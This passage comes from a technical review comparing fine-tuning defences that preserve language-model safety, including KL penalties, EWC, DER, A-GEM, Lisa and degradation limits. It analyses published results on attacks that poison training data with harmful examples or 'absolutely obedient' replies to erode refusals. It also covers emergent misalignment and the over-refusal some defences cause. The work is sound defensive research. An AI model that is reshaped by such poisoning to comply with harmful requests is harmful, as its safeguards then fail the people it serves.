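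Bach and Tran chose λ separately for each dataset by checking results on held-out data. They used larger values for risky datasets and 0.1 for a set of commonsense reasoning questions, a tenth of the lowest value in their sweep. They connect the small value to other research in which models that reason better are also safer. A simpler explanation is that a strong penalty could hardly have improved safety, because the attack success rate was only 0.19% after training on the commonsense questions with plain LoRA.

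On that dataset, the penalty appeared to improve capability. It raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 67.8% at LoRA rank 16, and from 54.8% to 70.8% at rank 64. Plain LoRA trains more parameters at rank 64, so its drop in accuracy suggests unstable training. A penalty that keeps the model near its starting point would help with that, but a lower learning rate might too, so these results don't establish that the penalty improves on a well-tuned run.

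Coefficients from different methods aren't comparable either, because the penalties they multiply are on different scales. A 10% share of replayed data corresponds to a λ of 0.11, while safety token regularization uses 1 or 2 and PACT uses 3, but PACT isn't necessarily the strictest. If the logit of a single safety token shifts by 2, the squared penalty is 4 before weighting, whereas a divergence between two similar sets of probabilities is often a small fraction of 1.

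### Weights that follow the risk

If the right strength depends on the data, it may help to vary it during training. *Learning to Stay Safe* does this with a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1 for each batch of examples. One version gets the score from a simple classifier that reads the aligned model's activations before it answers. Another asks a separate language model to judge the responses. The loss is

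$$(1-\beta)\, L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}}(\theta), \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s,$$

where $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the aligned model on the training examples. When the risk score is 0, the divergence has one ninth of the weight of the task loss, and when the score is 1, it has nine times the weight. In terms of λ, the range is from 0.11 to 9.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what these weights do. Suppose the training data always continue a prompt with a particular token, and the aligned model gives that token a probability $q$. With the form of divergence that the paper's implementation computes, the loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives the token a probability of

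$$p = (1-\beta) + \beta q.$$

The model therefore ends up at a weighted average of the data and the aligned model. If the token begins a harmful answer and $q = 0.01$, then $p$ is about 0.90 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.11 at $\beta = 0.9$. If the token belongs to a maths solution and $q = 0.3$, the two values are 0.93 and 0.37. A fixed $\beta$ of 0.9 would block most of the harmful and useful learning, while a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 would allow both. An accurate risk score could block the harmful learning and allow the useful learning, but only if the model can treat the two kinds of prompt separately, which the refined safety bound also required.

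The researchers ran a sweep with fixed weights to choose the range for β. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes, with the task loss and the divergence each weighted at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. With a task weight of 0.9 and a divergence weight of 0.1, the attack success rate was above 89%. With the weights reversed, it was 9.3% for Qwen and 6.7% for Llama. Neither setting has a task accuracy to report, because the only task in the data was answering harmful requests.

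In the main experiment on the same kind of data, the adaptive version reached 9.06% for Qwen and 6.67% for Llama, about the same as the best fixed setting. This is expected, because if every example is harmful, the risk score should always be high, so the adaptive weight stays near 0.9 and the two methods are almost identical. The experiment shows that the adaptive method reacts to harmful data, but it cannot show that adapting is useful.

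Mixed data would provide a fairer test, and *Learning to Stay Safe* includes some experiments with it. When harmful examples made up 1% of the Alpaca data, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 89.33% with plain fine-tuning and 3.21% with adaptive weights. A judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to reference answers 80% of the time with plain fine-tuning and 79% with adaptive weights, so adaptive weights reduced capability very little. But these experiments don't include a fixed $\beta$ of 0.5 or 0.9, so they don't show how much a well-tuned fixed weight would have reduced capability.

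The closest comparison is with constrained SFT, which despite its name is another penalty with preset coefficients. It discourages changes most strongly on the first few tokens of an answer. On the mixed data, it gave attack success rates of 3.33% to 12.00%, and the adaptive method gave 1.00% to 9.00%. But across three of the five models, the adaptive method's rate is exactly 4.00 points lower in 14 of 15 comparisons. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount so often, and other researchers should reproduce these figures before anyone relies on them.

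Results on clean GSM8K data are more mixed:

| Model | Attack success: plain / constrained SFT / adaptive | Accuracy: before training / plain / constrained SFT / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 29.0% / 22.3% / 19.0% | 86.7% / 65.8% / 69.0% / 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% / 3.7% / 2.7% | 79.4% / 73.6% / 75.1% / 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.7% / 1.3% / 1.0% | 72.6% / 62.8% / 65.0% / 65.5% |
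| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% / 12.7% / 11.7% | 89.2% / 74.1% / 79.3% / 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0% / 20.0% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 66.6% / 72.9% / 70.2% |

The adaptive method had the lowest attack success for every model, though often by only a point. Constrained SFT was more accurate than the adaptive method for both Qwen models. Both methods were more accurate than plain fine-tuning for every model, but plain fine-tuning on maths problems made four of the five models worse at maths. When training itself does damage, any penalty that limits change will look good, and each of these four models would have been most accurate with no fine-tuning at all. The table is therefore weak evidence of how much either penalty would reduce accuracy on a task that the model needs to learn.

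An adaptive weight also depends on an accurate risk score. The researchers trained the activation classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones like those in Alpaca and GSM8K, the tasks in their experiments. A request for a bomb recipe is easy to tell from a maths problem, but medical or computer-security data would be harder because many legitimate examples resemble harmful ones. A false alarm would multiply the relative weight of the penalty by up to 81. If the classifier is accurate, a developer could instead delete the examples it flags and train on the rest with a small fixed penalty. The paper does not include this approach in its comparison.

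The score can also miss harmful training data that doesn't look harmful. In one experiment, researchers trained models on 100 examples that taught them to describe themselves as absolutely obedient and to begin every reply by agreeing. For Qwen2.5-7B, plain fine-tuning on these examples raised the attack success rate from 3.4% to 22.8%, and the adaptive method reduced it only to 16.0%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the attack success rate was lower with constrained SFT (1.0%) than with the adaptive method (3.5%). A preset penalty on the opening tokens applies to such examples even if nothing identifies them as risky.

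## Experiments that compare methods at one setting

Most papers that compare several safety methods run each one at a single strength, so they produce one point per method instead of a curve. Alssum and colleagues made one of the broadest such comparisons. They treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and they test existing methods for preventing it.

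The experiments started from the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Each model first received safety training on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful, then LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film reviews or 10,000 Python tasks. The experiments compared the methods on all three tasks for Llama-2, but only on maths for the other two models. Methods that need safety data during fine-tuning received 250 or 500 examples, equal to 5% of the task data.

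### How the methods work

Fang and colleagues divide safety-preserving methods into those that limit how far the model diverges from the original and those that mix in safety data. Alssum and colleagues tested both kinds.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises distance from the aligned weights, but counts some weights more heavily than others:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{s,i})^2.$$

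$F_i$ estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to weight $i$. If $F_i$ is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. This should help with the main drawback of the plain distance penalty that Chen and colleagues tested, which restricts harmless directions as much as harmful ones. But EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately. Suppose the safety loss depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising both by 1 changes the sum by 2, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged, yet EWC gives both moves the same penalty.

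Learning without forgetting (LwF) compares activations on the task examples:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_s}(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. LwF needs no safety data. If the hidden states matched exactly and the output layer stayed the same, the model would answer task prompts as it did before fine-tuning and learn nothing, so $\lambda$ must be set to let the hidden states change somewhat.

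Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful prompts, their refusals and the logits $z$ that the aligned model produced for them. It then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the current model's logits. There is no loss on the text of the refusal itself. The target is whatever the aligned model did, including any reluctance to refuse.

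A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) has no penalty. Before each update, it computes the task gradient $g$ and the gradient $g_s$ of the safety loss on stored refusals. If their dot product is negative, a step on the task would raise the safety loss, and A-GEM replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s.$$

With $g = (-2, 3)$ and $g_s = (1, 0)$, the dot product is −2 and the new gradient is $(0, 3)$. Alssum and colleagues write that this ensures the safety loss on stored examples does not increase, but that holds only to a first approximation, because the loss is curved and each step has a finite length.

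SafeLoRA changes the LoRA update after training. It takes the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model as a safety direction and projects the update onto it, which removes the part of the update that AsFT penalises during training. However, the projection keeps movement both ways along the safety direction, so an update that moved the weights straight back towards the unaligned model would remain unchanged.

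Lisa separates training on safety data from training on task data and penalises how far the weights move within each phase. SafeInstr mixes refusals into the task data. When refusals make up 5% of the data, this corresponds to a fixed penalty with $\lambda = 0.05$. Refresh Learning also replays refusals, but before each update it takes a small step that undoes some learning, mostly in weights that matter little to safety. MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of two changes from the base model, one measured after safety training and the other after fine-tuning.

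| Method | What it restricts | How it enforces the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Distance of the weights, by sensitivity | Fixed penalty |
| LwF | Hidden states on task examples | Fixed penalty |
| DER | Logits on stored refusals | Fixed penalty |
| SafeInstr | Loss on stored refusals | Fixed penalty, through the data mixture |
| Lisa | Loss on safety data and distance within each phase | Alternating phases with a fixed penalty |
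| A-GEM | Rise in safety loss at each step | Projection of each update |
| SafeLoRA | Direction of the final update | Projection after training |

None of these methods adjusts $\lambda$ to meet a limit, so the comparison mainly tests what to restrict. It provides little evidence on whether constraints or penalties enforce a restriction better.

### Results on harmless data

The table gives attack success and task accuracy for Llama-2 after fine-tuning on data with no harmful examples.

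| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
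| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |

The three methods that store refusals kept attack success below 2% on every task. DER and A-GEM lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy. The maths test has only 500 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly two points. Even the 2.8-point loss is therefore uncertain, and DER and A-GEM differ by just three questions.

EWC did badly on both maths and code. On maths it was close to plain fine-tuning, with slightly lower accuracy and an attack success rate of 44.8%. On code it reduced accuracy from 20.7% to 8.5%, or from 34 solved problems to 14, and was still less safe than DER or A-GEM. The penalty looks too weak for maths and too strong for code, but it is hard to tell because Alssum and colleagues don't report the coefficients.

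### What a single point can show

Testing each method at a single setting can sometimes show that changing one method's strictness would not let it match another. On code, A-GEM was both safer and more accurate than EWC. If making a method stricter lowers both its attack success and its accuracy, EWC would lose even more accuracy in matching A-GEM's safety. Under that assumption, no choice of $\lambda$ would let EWC match A-GEM on both measures, although a different learning rate or a better estimate of $F_i$ might.

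The same reasoning can't settle the comparison on maths, where EWC was 1.2 points more accurate than A-GEM but much less safe. A stricter EWC might have beaten A-GEM or lost to it. The reasoning also assumes that safety increases with the strength of the method, which isn't always true, since GR-SAP and PACT were both safest at an intermediate strength. Because these experiments compare methods at single settings, they generally can't show whether one family of methods is better or was just better tuned.

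Lisa balanced safety and accuracy differently on the other two models. Plain fine-tuning on maths gave Mistral an attack success rate of 83.7% and an accuracy of 49.8%. With Lisa these were 19.5% and 48.4%, so Lisa preserved most of the accuracy but left many harmful answers. On Gemma, Lisa cut the attack success rate from 78.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 30.4% to 21.0%. The sensible next step would be to make Lisa stricter on Mistral and looser on Gemma.

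DER was more consistent, with an attack success rate of 7.1% and accuracy of 48.2% on Mistral, and 4.0% and 32.6% on Gemma. It beat LwF on both measures for both models. The largest gap was in accuracy on Mistral, where LwF scored 36.6%. Alssum and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, but a gap of almost 12 points is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions alone.

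### When some of the data is harmful

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the task data with harmful requests and answers. The last column of the table shows how often the models refused harmless but suspicious-looking prompts after maths training. Alssum and colleagues reported this for only some methods.

| Method | Maths: attack success / accuracy | Reviews: attack success | Code: attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
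|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% / 22.4% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 1.3% |
| DER | 2.3% / 20.8% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Lisa | 1.8% / 20.0% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 18.0% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% / 21.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% | – |
| A-GEM | 16.6% / 20.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% | – |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4% / 23.0% | 72.4% | 35.5% | – |

A-GEM was nearly as safe as DER on clean maths data but much less safe here. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between harmful examples and safety training. Another likely reason is that A-GEM only blocks steps that would raise the safety loss and does nothing to lower the loss once it has risen, whereas DER's penalty pulls the logits back harder the further they drift.

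This weakness may not apply to every projection method. Zhang and colleagues report that their newer method improved safety throughout long runs on harmful data, maths and code. MMLU scores typically changed by no more than about one point. Their method removes the part of each update that conflicts with a small set of safety directions, whereas A-GEM uses a single average gradient.

LwF's results warrant caution because its attack success rates are identical in the clean and poisoned tables on all three tasks, at 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%. Its accuracy is also identical on maths and reviews, and differs by one problem on code. Yet the same harmful data made plain fine-tuning on reviews far less safe. At a poison ratio of 0.2, LwF's attack success rate on maths rises to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

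A sudden collapse is possible, but separate training runs would be unlikely to match so closely before it. Results from one condition may have ended up in both tables. If they came from the clean runs, it is unknown how well LwF resists 10% poison, and the over-refusal figure of 3.0% may come from a model that was never trained on harmful data.

DER and Lisa greatly reduced attack success and lowered maths accuracy by about two points, but models trained with either method also refused roughly one harmless prompt in six. After training on code with Lisa, the refusal rate was 23.5%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that extra safety data makes the models oversensitive. They don't give the aligned models' refusal rates before fine-tuning, so DER may have increased over-refusal or simply preserved it.

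Storing fewer refusals made little difference to attack success. After poisoned maths training, DER's attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50, while accuracy was 20.8% and 21.8% respectively. This comparison varies the amount of stored data, not $\lambda$, so it doesn't show the method's usual trade-off curve.

### Imitating refusals or matching logits

DER was safer than SafeInstr in the poisoned test, although both use stored refusals. This could be because matching logits works better than training on the text, or because DER's penalty was stronger. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested logit matching and text training separately with the same stored examples. The study fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. Each stage had 5,000 task examples and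 500 stored ones (350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers).

Training Mistral on the stored text lowered attack success on HarmBench by an average of 51.1 points compared with the original model, but raised refusals of harmless prompts on the hard part of OR-Bench by 53.4 points. Matching logits lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Training on the text also changed both measures more than matching logits did for Llama. Combining the two methods moderated the over-refusal and left task scores largely unchanged, so a developer who checked only task scores would have missed the increase in over-refusal.

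The methods' different training targets partly explain the result. Mistral must have answered more than half of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, and matching its original logits preserves that behaviour. Training on refusals teaches it to respond more safely than it did before, much as GR-SAP did by rewriting unsafe answers.

The two signals may also differ in strength. Both had a coefficient of 1, but the logit penalty averages over every token in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, shifting ten logits by 5 each adds only $250/32{,}000 \approx 0.008$ to the loss, whereas the loss on the text of a refusal can easily be a hundred times larger. Relative to the original Mistral model, both methods gained about one point of safety for each additional point of over-refusal, as a single method might at two strengths. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe logit matching as adding a fraction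 of the other method's over-refusal, but it also achieved only a fraction of the reduction in attack success.

A model's refusal direction is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, matching logits preserved the original direction better than training on refusals did, but training on refusals gave lower attack success. This is evidence against judging a method by how closely it preserves the aligned model's internal state, the quantity LwF restricts.

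### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Besides a loss of refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to prevent this during training, including a penalty on the KL divergence from the aligned model, computed on the task examples, and mixing general instructions with good answers into the training data. Mixing in data is itself a fixed penalty, so this experiment too compares choices of what to restrict.

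They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in each of several fields. For the main comparison they used $\lambda = 0.1$ and 5% general data, values they chose from sweeps. The table shows the sweeps for medical advice. The second column is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and the third is the same share for medical questions, which measures whether the model learned its training data.

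| Setting | Broad misbehaviour | Narrow behaviour learned | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.8% | 51.7% | 11.2% |
| KL, λ = 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 4.3% |
| KL, λ = 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 2.9% |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.5% |
| KL, λ = 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% general data | 12.7% | 51.6% | 12.4% |
| 5% general data | 4.4% | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| 20% general data | 3.1% | 51.3% | 28.3% |
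| 50% general data | 0.5% | 50.8% | 29.6% |

At the two settings in the main comparison, the KL penalty prevented more broad misbehaviour, while mixing in general data interfered less with learning. The curves are more informative, and show that with 50% general data, broad misbehaviour was lower than with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the model still learned almost everything in its training data. On these two measures, mixing in general data is clearly better where strong protection is needed.

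Kaczér and colleagues count narrow misbehaviour, such as harmful medical advice, as successful learning, although a provider might want to prevent that too. The result is still relevant to harmless tasks, because a KL penalty on task examples opposes whatever the model would learn from them. General data mostly involve other prompts, so a penalty on them conflicts less with the task, as the refined safety bound would suggest.

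The methods rank in the opposite order on coherence, because the KL penalty made answers more coherent and large amounts of general data made them less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues reduced this drawback by selecting general examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, then removing refusals. Mixed in at 5%, these examples reduced broad misbehaviour to 1.5%, with narrow learning at 52.4% and incoherence at 10.6%.

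One experiment tested harmless learning with made-up arithmetic tasks in which the operators exchange meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. On three versions of the task, accuracy was 30.0%, 34.3% and 37.7% after plain fine-tuning, but 0%, 1% and 0% with the KL penalty, the same as without training. Mixing in general data caused no such failure. The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew. Accuracy there was 44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% with plain fine-tuning and 40.9% with general data mixed in.

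These tasks differ in how much the model's existing predictions have to change. The model already made strong predictions about what a plus sign means, but few about Faroese. Still, the complete failure on arithmetic is surprising at $\lambda = 0.1$, because in the earlier calculation for *Learning to Stay Safe*, a weight this small would let the model give each new token a probability of at least 0.91. The penalty and the task loss may be on different scales, for example if the code sums the divergence over tokens but averages the task loss. The effective penalty would then be stronger for long answers, such as worked arithmetic, than for short Faroese ones.

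Kaczér and colleagues tested the KL penalty on arithmetic only at $\lambda = 0.1$, so a smaller value might have allowed learning. In the medical test, a penalty with $\lambda = 0.03$ halved broad misbehaviour without reducing narrow learning. The Faroese gain is also uncertain because it comes from a single run, and the repeat with five random seeds did not include the KL penalty.

One experiment tested several strengths of KL penalty while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing the model examples of them. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, and to 87.7% with a KL coefficient of 0.1. It rose only to 78.3% at 0.3, and at 1.0 it fell to 61.3%, lower than before training. Whether a KL penalty "blocks learning" therefore depends on its coefficient.

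### Conflicting results for the same methods

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested EWC and a KL penalty on newer models. Their own method computes the length of each training example's gradient and keeps the fifth of each batch closest to the median length, without directly changing the loss or the weights. In the Dolly data, the examples with the largest gradients had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, that clashed with the model's wordy style. This is consistent with Fraser and colleagues' finding that harm comes mainly from new content or format.

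Three models were each fine-tuned on general instructions, then maths, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table gives average attack success and task accuracy over these stages. O-LoRA confines each task's update to directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 46.5% | 16.6% / 54.2% |
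| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% / 58.9% | 31.9% / 46.8% | 11.8% / 55.0% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% / 61.0% | 43.6% / 46.4% | 17.8% / 54.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% / 59.5% | 40.2% / 46.2% | 14.1% / 55.0% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% / 55.7% | 23.3% / 47.9% | 6.8% / 58.8% |
| Medium-gradient fifth | 10.2% / 60.9% | 18.3% / 46.4% | 6.0% / 58.1% |

Bach and colleagues' figures show EWC slightly improving safety on Llama-3.1, at 40.2% against 44.2% (lower is better), although they write that EWC "notably worsens" safety. On HarmBench, EWC had the higher rate, at 31.0% against 27.8%, but its standard deviation was 6.7 points. Neither test shows a clear effect, so EWC, as they ran it, seems to have done little for Llama-3.1, while it halved attack success for Qwen2.5.

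In these experiments, EWC changed average task accuracy by less than one point on every model, whereas in those of Alssum and colleagues it removed most of Llama-2's coding gains or left the model unsafe. Results for the KL penalty are just as inconsistent. It reduced broad misbehaviour by about 90% in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments but barely affected attack success here. The harms and models differ, but task accuracy here was close to that of plain fine-tuning, which suggests that the penalty may also have been too weak to matter. Testing such a penalty as a baseline at only one strength can easily make all penalties of this kind look useless.

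The amount of training also matters. The proposed method trains on a fifth of the data, so training on a random fifth is a fairer comparison than plain fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1, random selection accounts for almost half of the reduction in attack success. The remaining drop, from 31.9% to 18.3%, is evidence that the choice of examples also helps, although the results varied widely between stages.

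Changing the order of the tasks reversed the safety ranking of EWC and random selection on Llama-3.1. When medical questions came before maths and reading comprehension came last, the attack success rate was 15.5% for EWC and 7.8% for random selection. When reading comprehension came second and maths came last, it was 12.8% for EWC and 15.5% for random selection. In both orders, the safer method was also less accurate, by about one point. The change in order may therefore have moved the two methods along similar trade-off curves between safety and accuracy, without making either better overall.

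## Experiments that hold safety to a limit during training

In the penalty experiments so far, researchers chose in advance how strong each penalty would be. Entesari and Fazlyab instead trained language models under a limit on how many safety examples the models could get worse on.

### Why an average can hide failures

The method first computes each safety example's degradation, which is how much its loss has risen relative to the aligned model. A degradation of 0.1 means the probability of the safe answer has fallen by about 10%, and a degradation of 2 means it has fallen by 86%, for example from 0.90 to 0.12.

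Suppose 5% of the prompts degrade by 2 and the rest don't change. The average degradation is 0.1, the same as if every prompt had degraded by 0.1. If half of the prompts also improve by 0.2, the average is zero, even though the same 5% still degrade by 2.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of examples whose degradation $\Delta_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

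The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so at most 5% of the examples may degrade by more than 0.1.

However, a count ignores severity. The 5% of prompts that degrade by 2 would just pass this limit, and they would still pass if they degraded by 20. A strict enough average can also limit how many prompts degrade badly. If no prompt improves, an average degradation of 0.005 guarantees that at most 5% of prompts degrade by more than 0.1, because 5% degrading by exactly 0.1 would already bring the average to 0.005.

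### A smooth substitute for the count

Gradient training can't use the count directly. Raising an example's degradation from 0.05 to 0.09 leaves the count unchanged, and crossing 0.1 makes it jump, so the count never has a useful slope. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each 0 or 1 with a ramp:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau)\bigr).$$

The ramp is never lower than the 0 or 1 it replaces, where 1 marks a failure, so if the ramp's average is at most $\alpha$, the share of failures is also at most $\alpha$.

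The main experiments use $\beta = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so the ramp simplifies to $10\Delta_i$ for an example that has degraded and 0 for one that has improved. Keeping its average at or below 0.05 means keeping the average degradation at or below 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. Despite its title, *Beyond Average Safety* therefore enforces a very strict kind of average in its experiments. The table applies three limits to some invented cases.

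| Case | Plain average (limit 0.1) | Share above 0.1 (limit 5%) | Average ramp (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt degrades by 0.09 | 0.09, allowed | 0%, allowed | 0.9, forbidden |
| 5% degrade by 2 | 0.1, allowed | 5%, allowed | 1.0, forbidden |
| 5% degrade by 2, half improve by 0.2 | 0, allowed | 5%, allowed | 1.0, forbidden |
| 0.2% degrade by 2 | 0.004, allowed | 0.2%, allowed | 0.04, allowed |

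Entesari and Fazlyab write that common substitutes emphasise the examples near or above the threshold. At these settings, the ramp has the same slope for every degraded example, whether it has degraded by 0.001 or by 2. An exponential curve, which they also discuss, would put more weight on the worst cases. But with the same $\beta$ and $\tau$ it equals 0.37 for an unchanged example, so even the aligned model would violate the limit of 0.05.

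### Correcting only the steps that threaten the limit

Let $g$ be the average ramp minus $\alpha$, so that the limit is $g \le 0$. At each step the method measures $g$, its gradient and the task gradient. It then requires $g$ to rise no faster than $-\kappa g$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This means $g$ can rise quickly when it is far below zero, cannot rise when it is at zero, and must fall when it is above zero.

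If the ordinary task step $-\nabla L_{\text{task}}$ meets this requirement, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that does:

$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}} + \kappa g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\right).$$

Suppose the task step is $(2, -3)$, the gradient of $g$ is $(1, 0)$ and $\kappa = 10$. The task step would raise $g$ at a rate of 2.

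| Current $g$ | Fastest permitted rise | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 | (2, −3), unchanged |
| −0.1 | 1 | (1, −3) |
| 0 | 0 | (0, −3) |
| 0.1 | −1 (a fall) | (−1, −3) |

A-GEM, the projection method that Alssum and colleagues tested, would use the step $(0, -3)$ in all four cases, so it gives up progress on the task even when the safety limit leaves room for it. Unlike in the Lagrangian method, $\lambda$ here depends only on the current measurements, so it doesn't lag behind violations.

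Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate. A single step can then go all the way to the limit, and a step that starts outside the limit should, under a linear approximation, return exactly to it.

The guarantee holds for exact values of $g$ and its gradient, but training estimates both from ten safety examples at a time. In a batch of ten, the share of failures can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If exactly 5% of all the examples exceed the threshold, about 40% of batches will contain at least one failure and seem to break the limit. If 15% exceed it, about a fifth of batches will contain none. The paper proposes adding a safety margin to the estimate, which makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

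The optimiser may weaken the guarantee further. The derivation assumes that each weight moves in proportion to the corrected gradient, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately. On its first step, AdamW moves all weights by about the same amount, so it turns a corrected gradient of $(1, 3)$ into a step along $(1, 1)$. This can raise the safety loss that the correction was meant to keep constant, unless the code applies the correction after the rescaling.

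### The test with half the data poisoned

The experiments used Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model first received safety training on 5,000 examples from BeaverTails. It was then fine-tuned for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful requests with harmful answers and half of which were film reviews, news stories or maths problems. The harmful score is based on the model's responses to 700 new harmful prompts.

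Entesari and Fazlyab compared their limit with seven defences. Three of them, Lisa, AsFT and SafeLoRA, were described earlier in this report. At every step, SafeGrad resolves conflicts between the task gradient and a second gradient, based on KL divergence, that favours aligned behaviour. SaLoRA removes a precomputed safety direction from each update. Vaccine and Booster act earlier, during safety training. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations so that it learns to tolerate later changes, and Booster simulates harmful training steps so that real ones do less damage.

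The table gives harmful scores and maths accuracy. "Before" is the original model, and "aligned" is the same model after the standard safety training.

| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 43.0% / 28.0% | 43.4% / 38.0% | 55.3% / 18.5% |
| Aligned | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
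| Limit on degradation | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
| AsFT | 34.8% / 13.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% | 79.6% / 20.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
| Lisa | 53.2% / 29.0% | 62.2% / 51.7% | 84.8% / 42.7% |
| Booster | 71.5% / 42.7% | 61.9% / 59.7% | 90.8% / 34.2% |

The limit kept the harmful score within about one point of the aligned model's on all three models. On Qwen-3.5-4B, however, maths accuracy was 36.6 points lower than with plain fine-tuning. AsFT and SafeLoRA were about as safe but gave even lower maths accuracy. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is among methods that keep harm at the aligned model's level. Among those methods, theirs had the highest accuracy on every model.

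However, the experiments ran the other methods at their published settings and did not vary how strongly each was applied. A looser SafeLoRA or a stricter SafeGrad might have matched the limit's results.

The results also varied between runs. When trained with the limit, Qwen-3.5-4B had a standard deviation of 11 points in maths accuracy over three seeds. In a separate comparison, the paper reports another run of the method that reached only 14.0%, about the same as AsFT.

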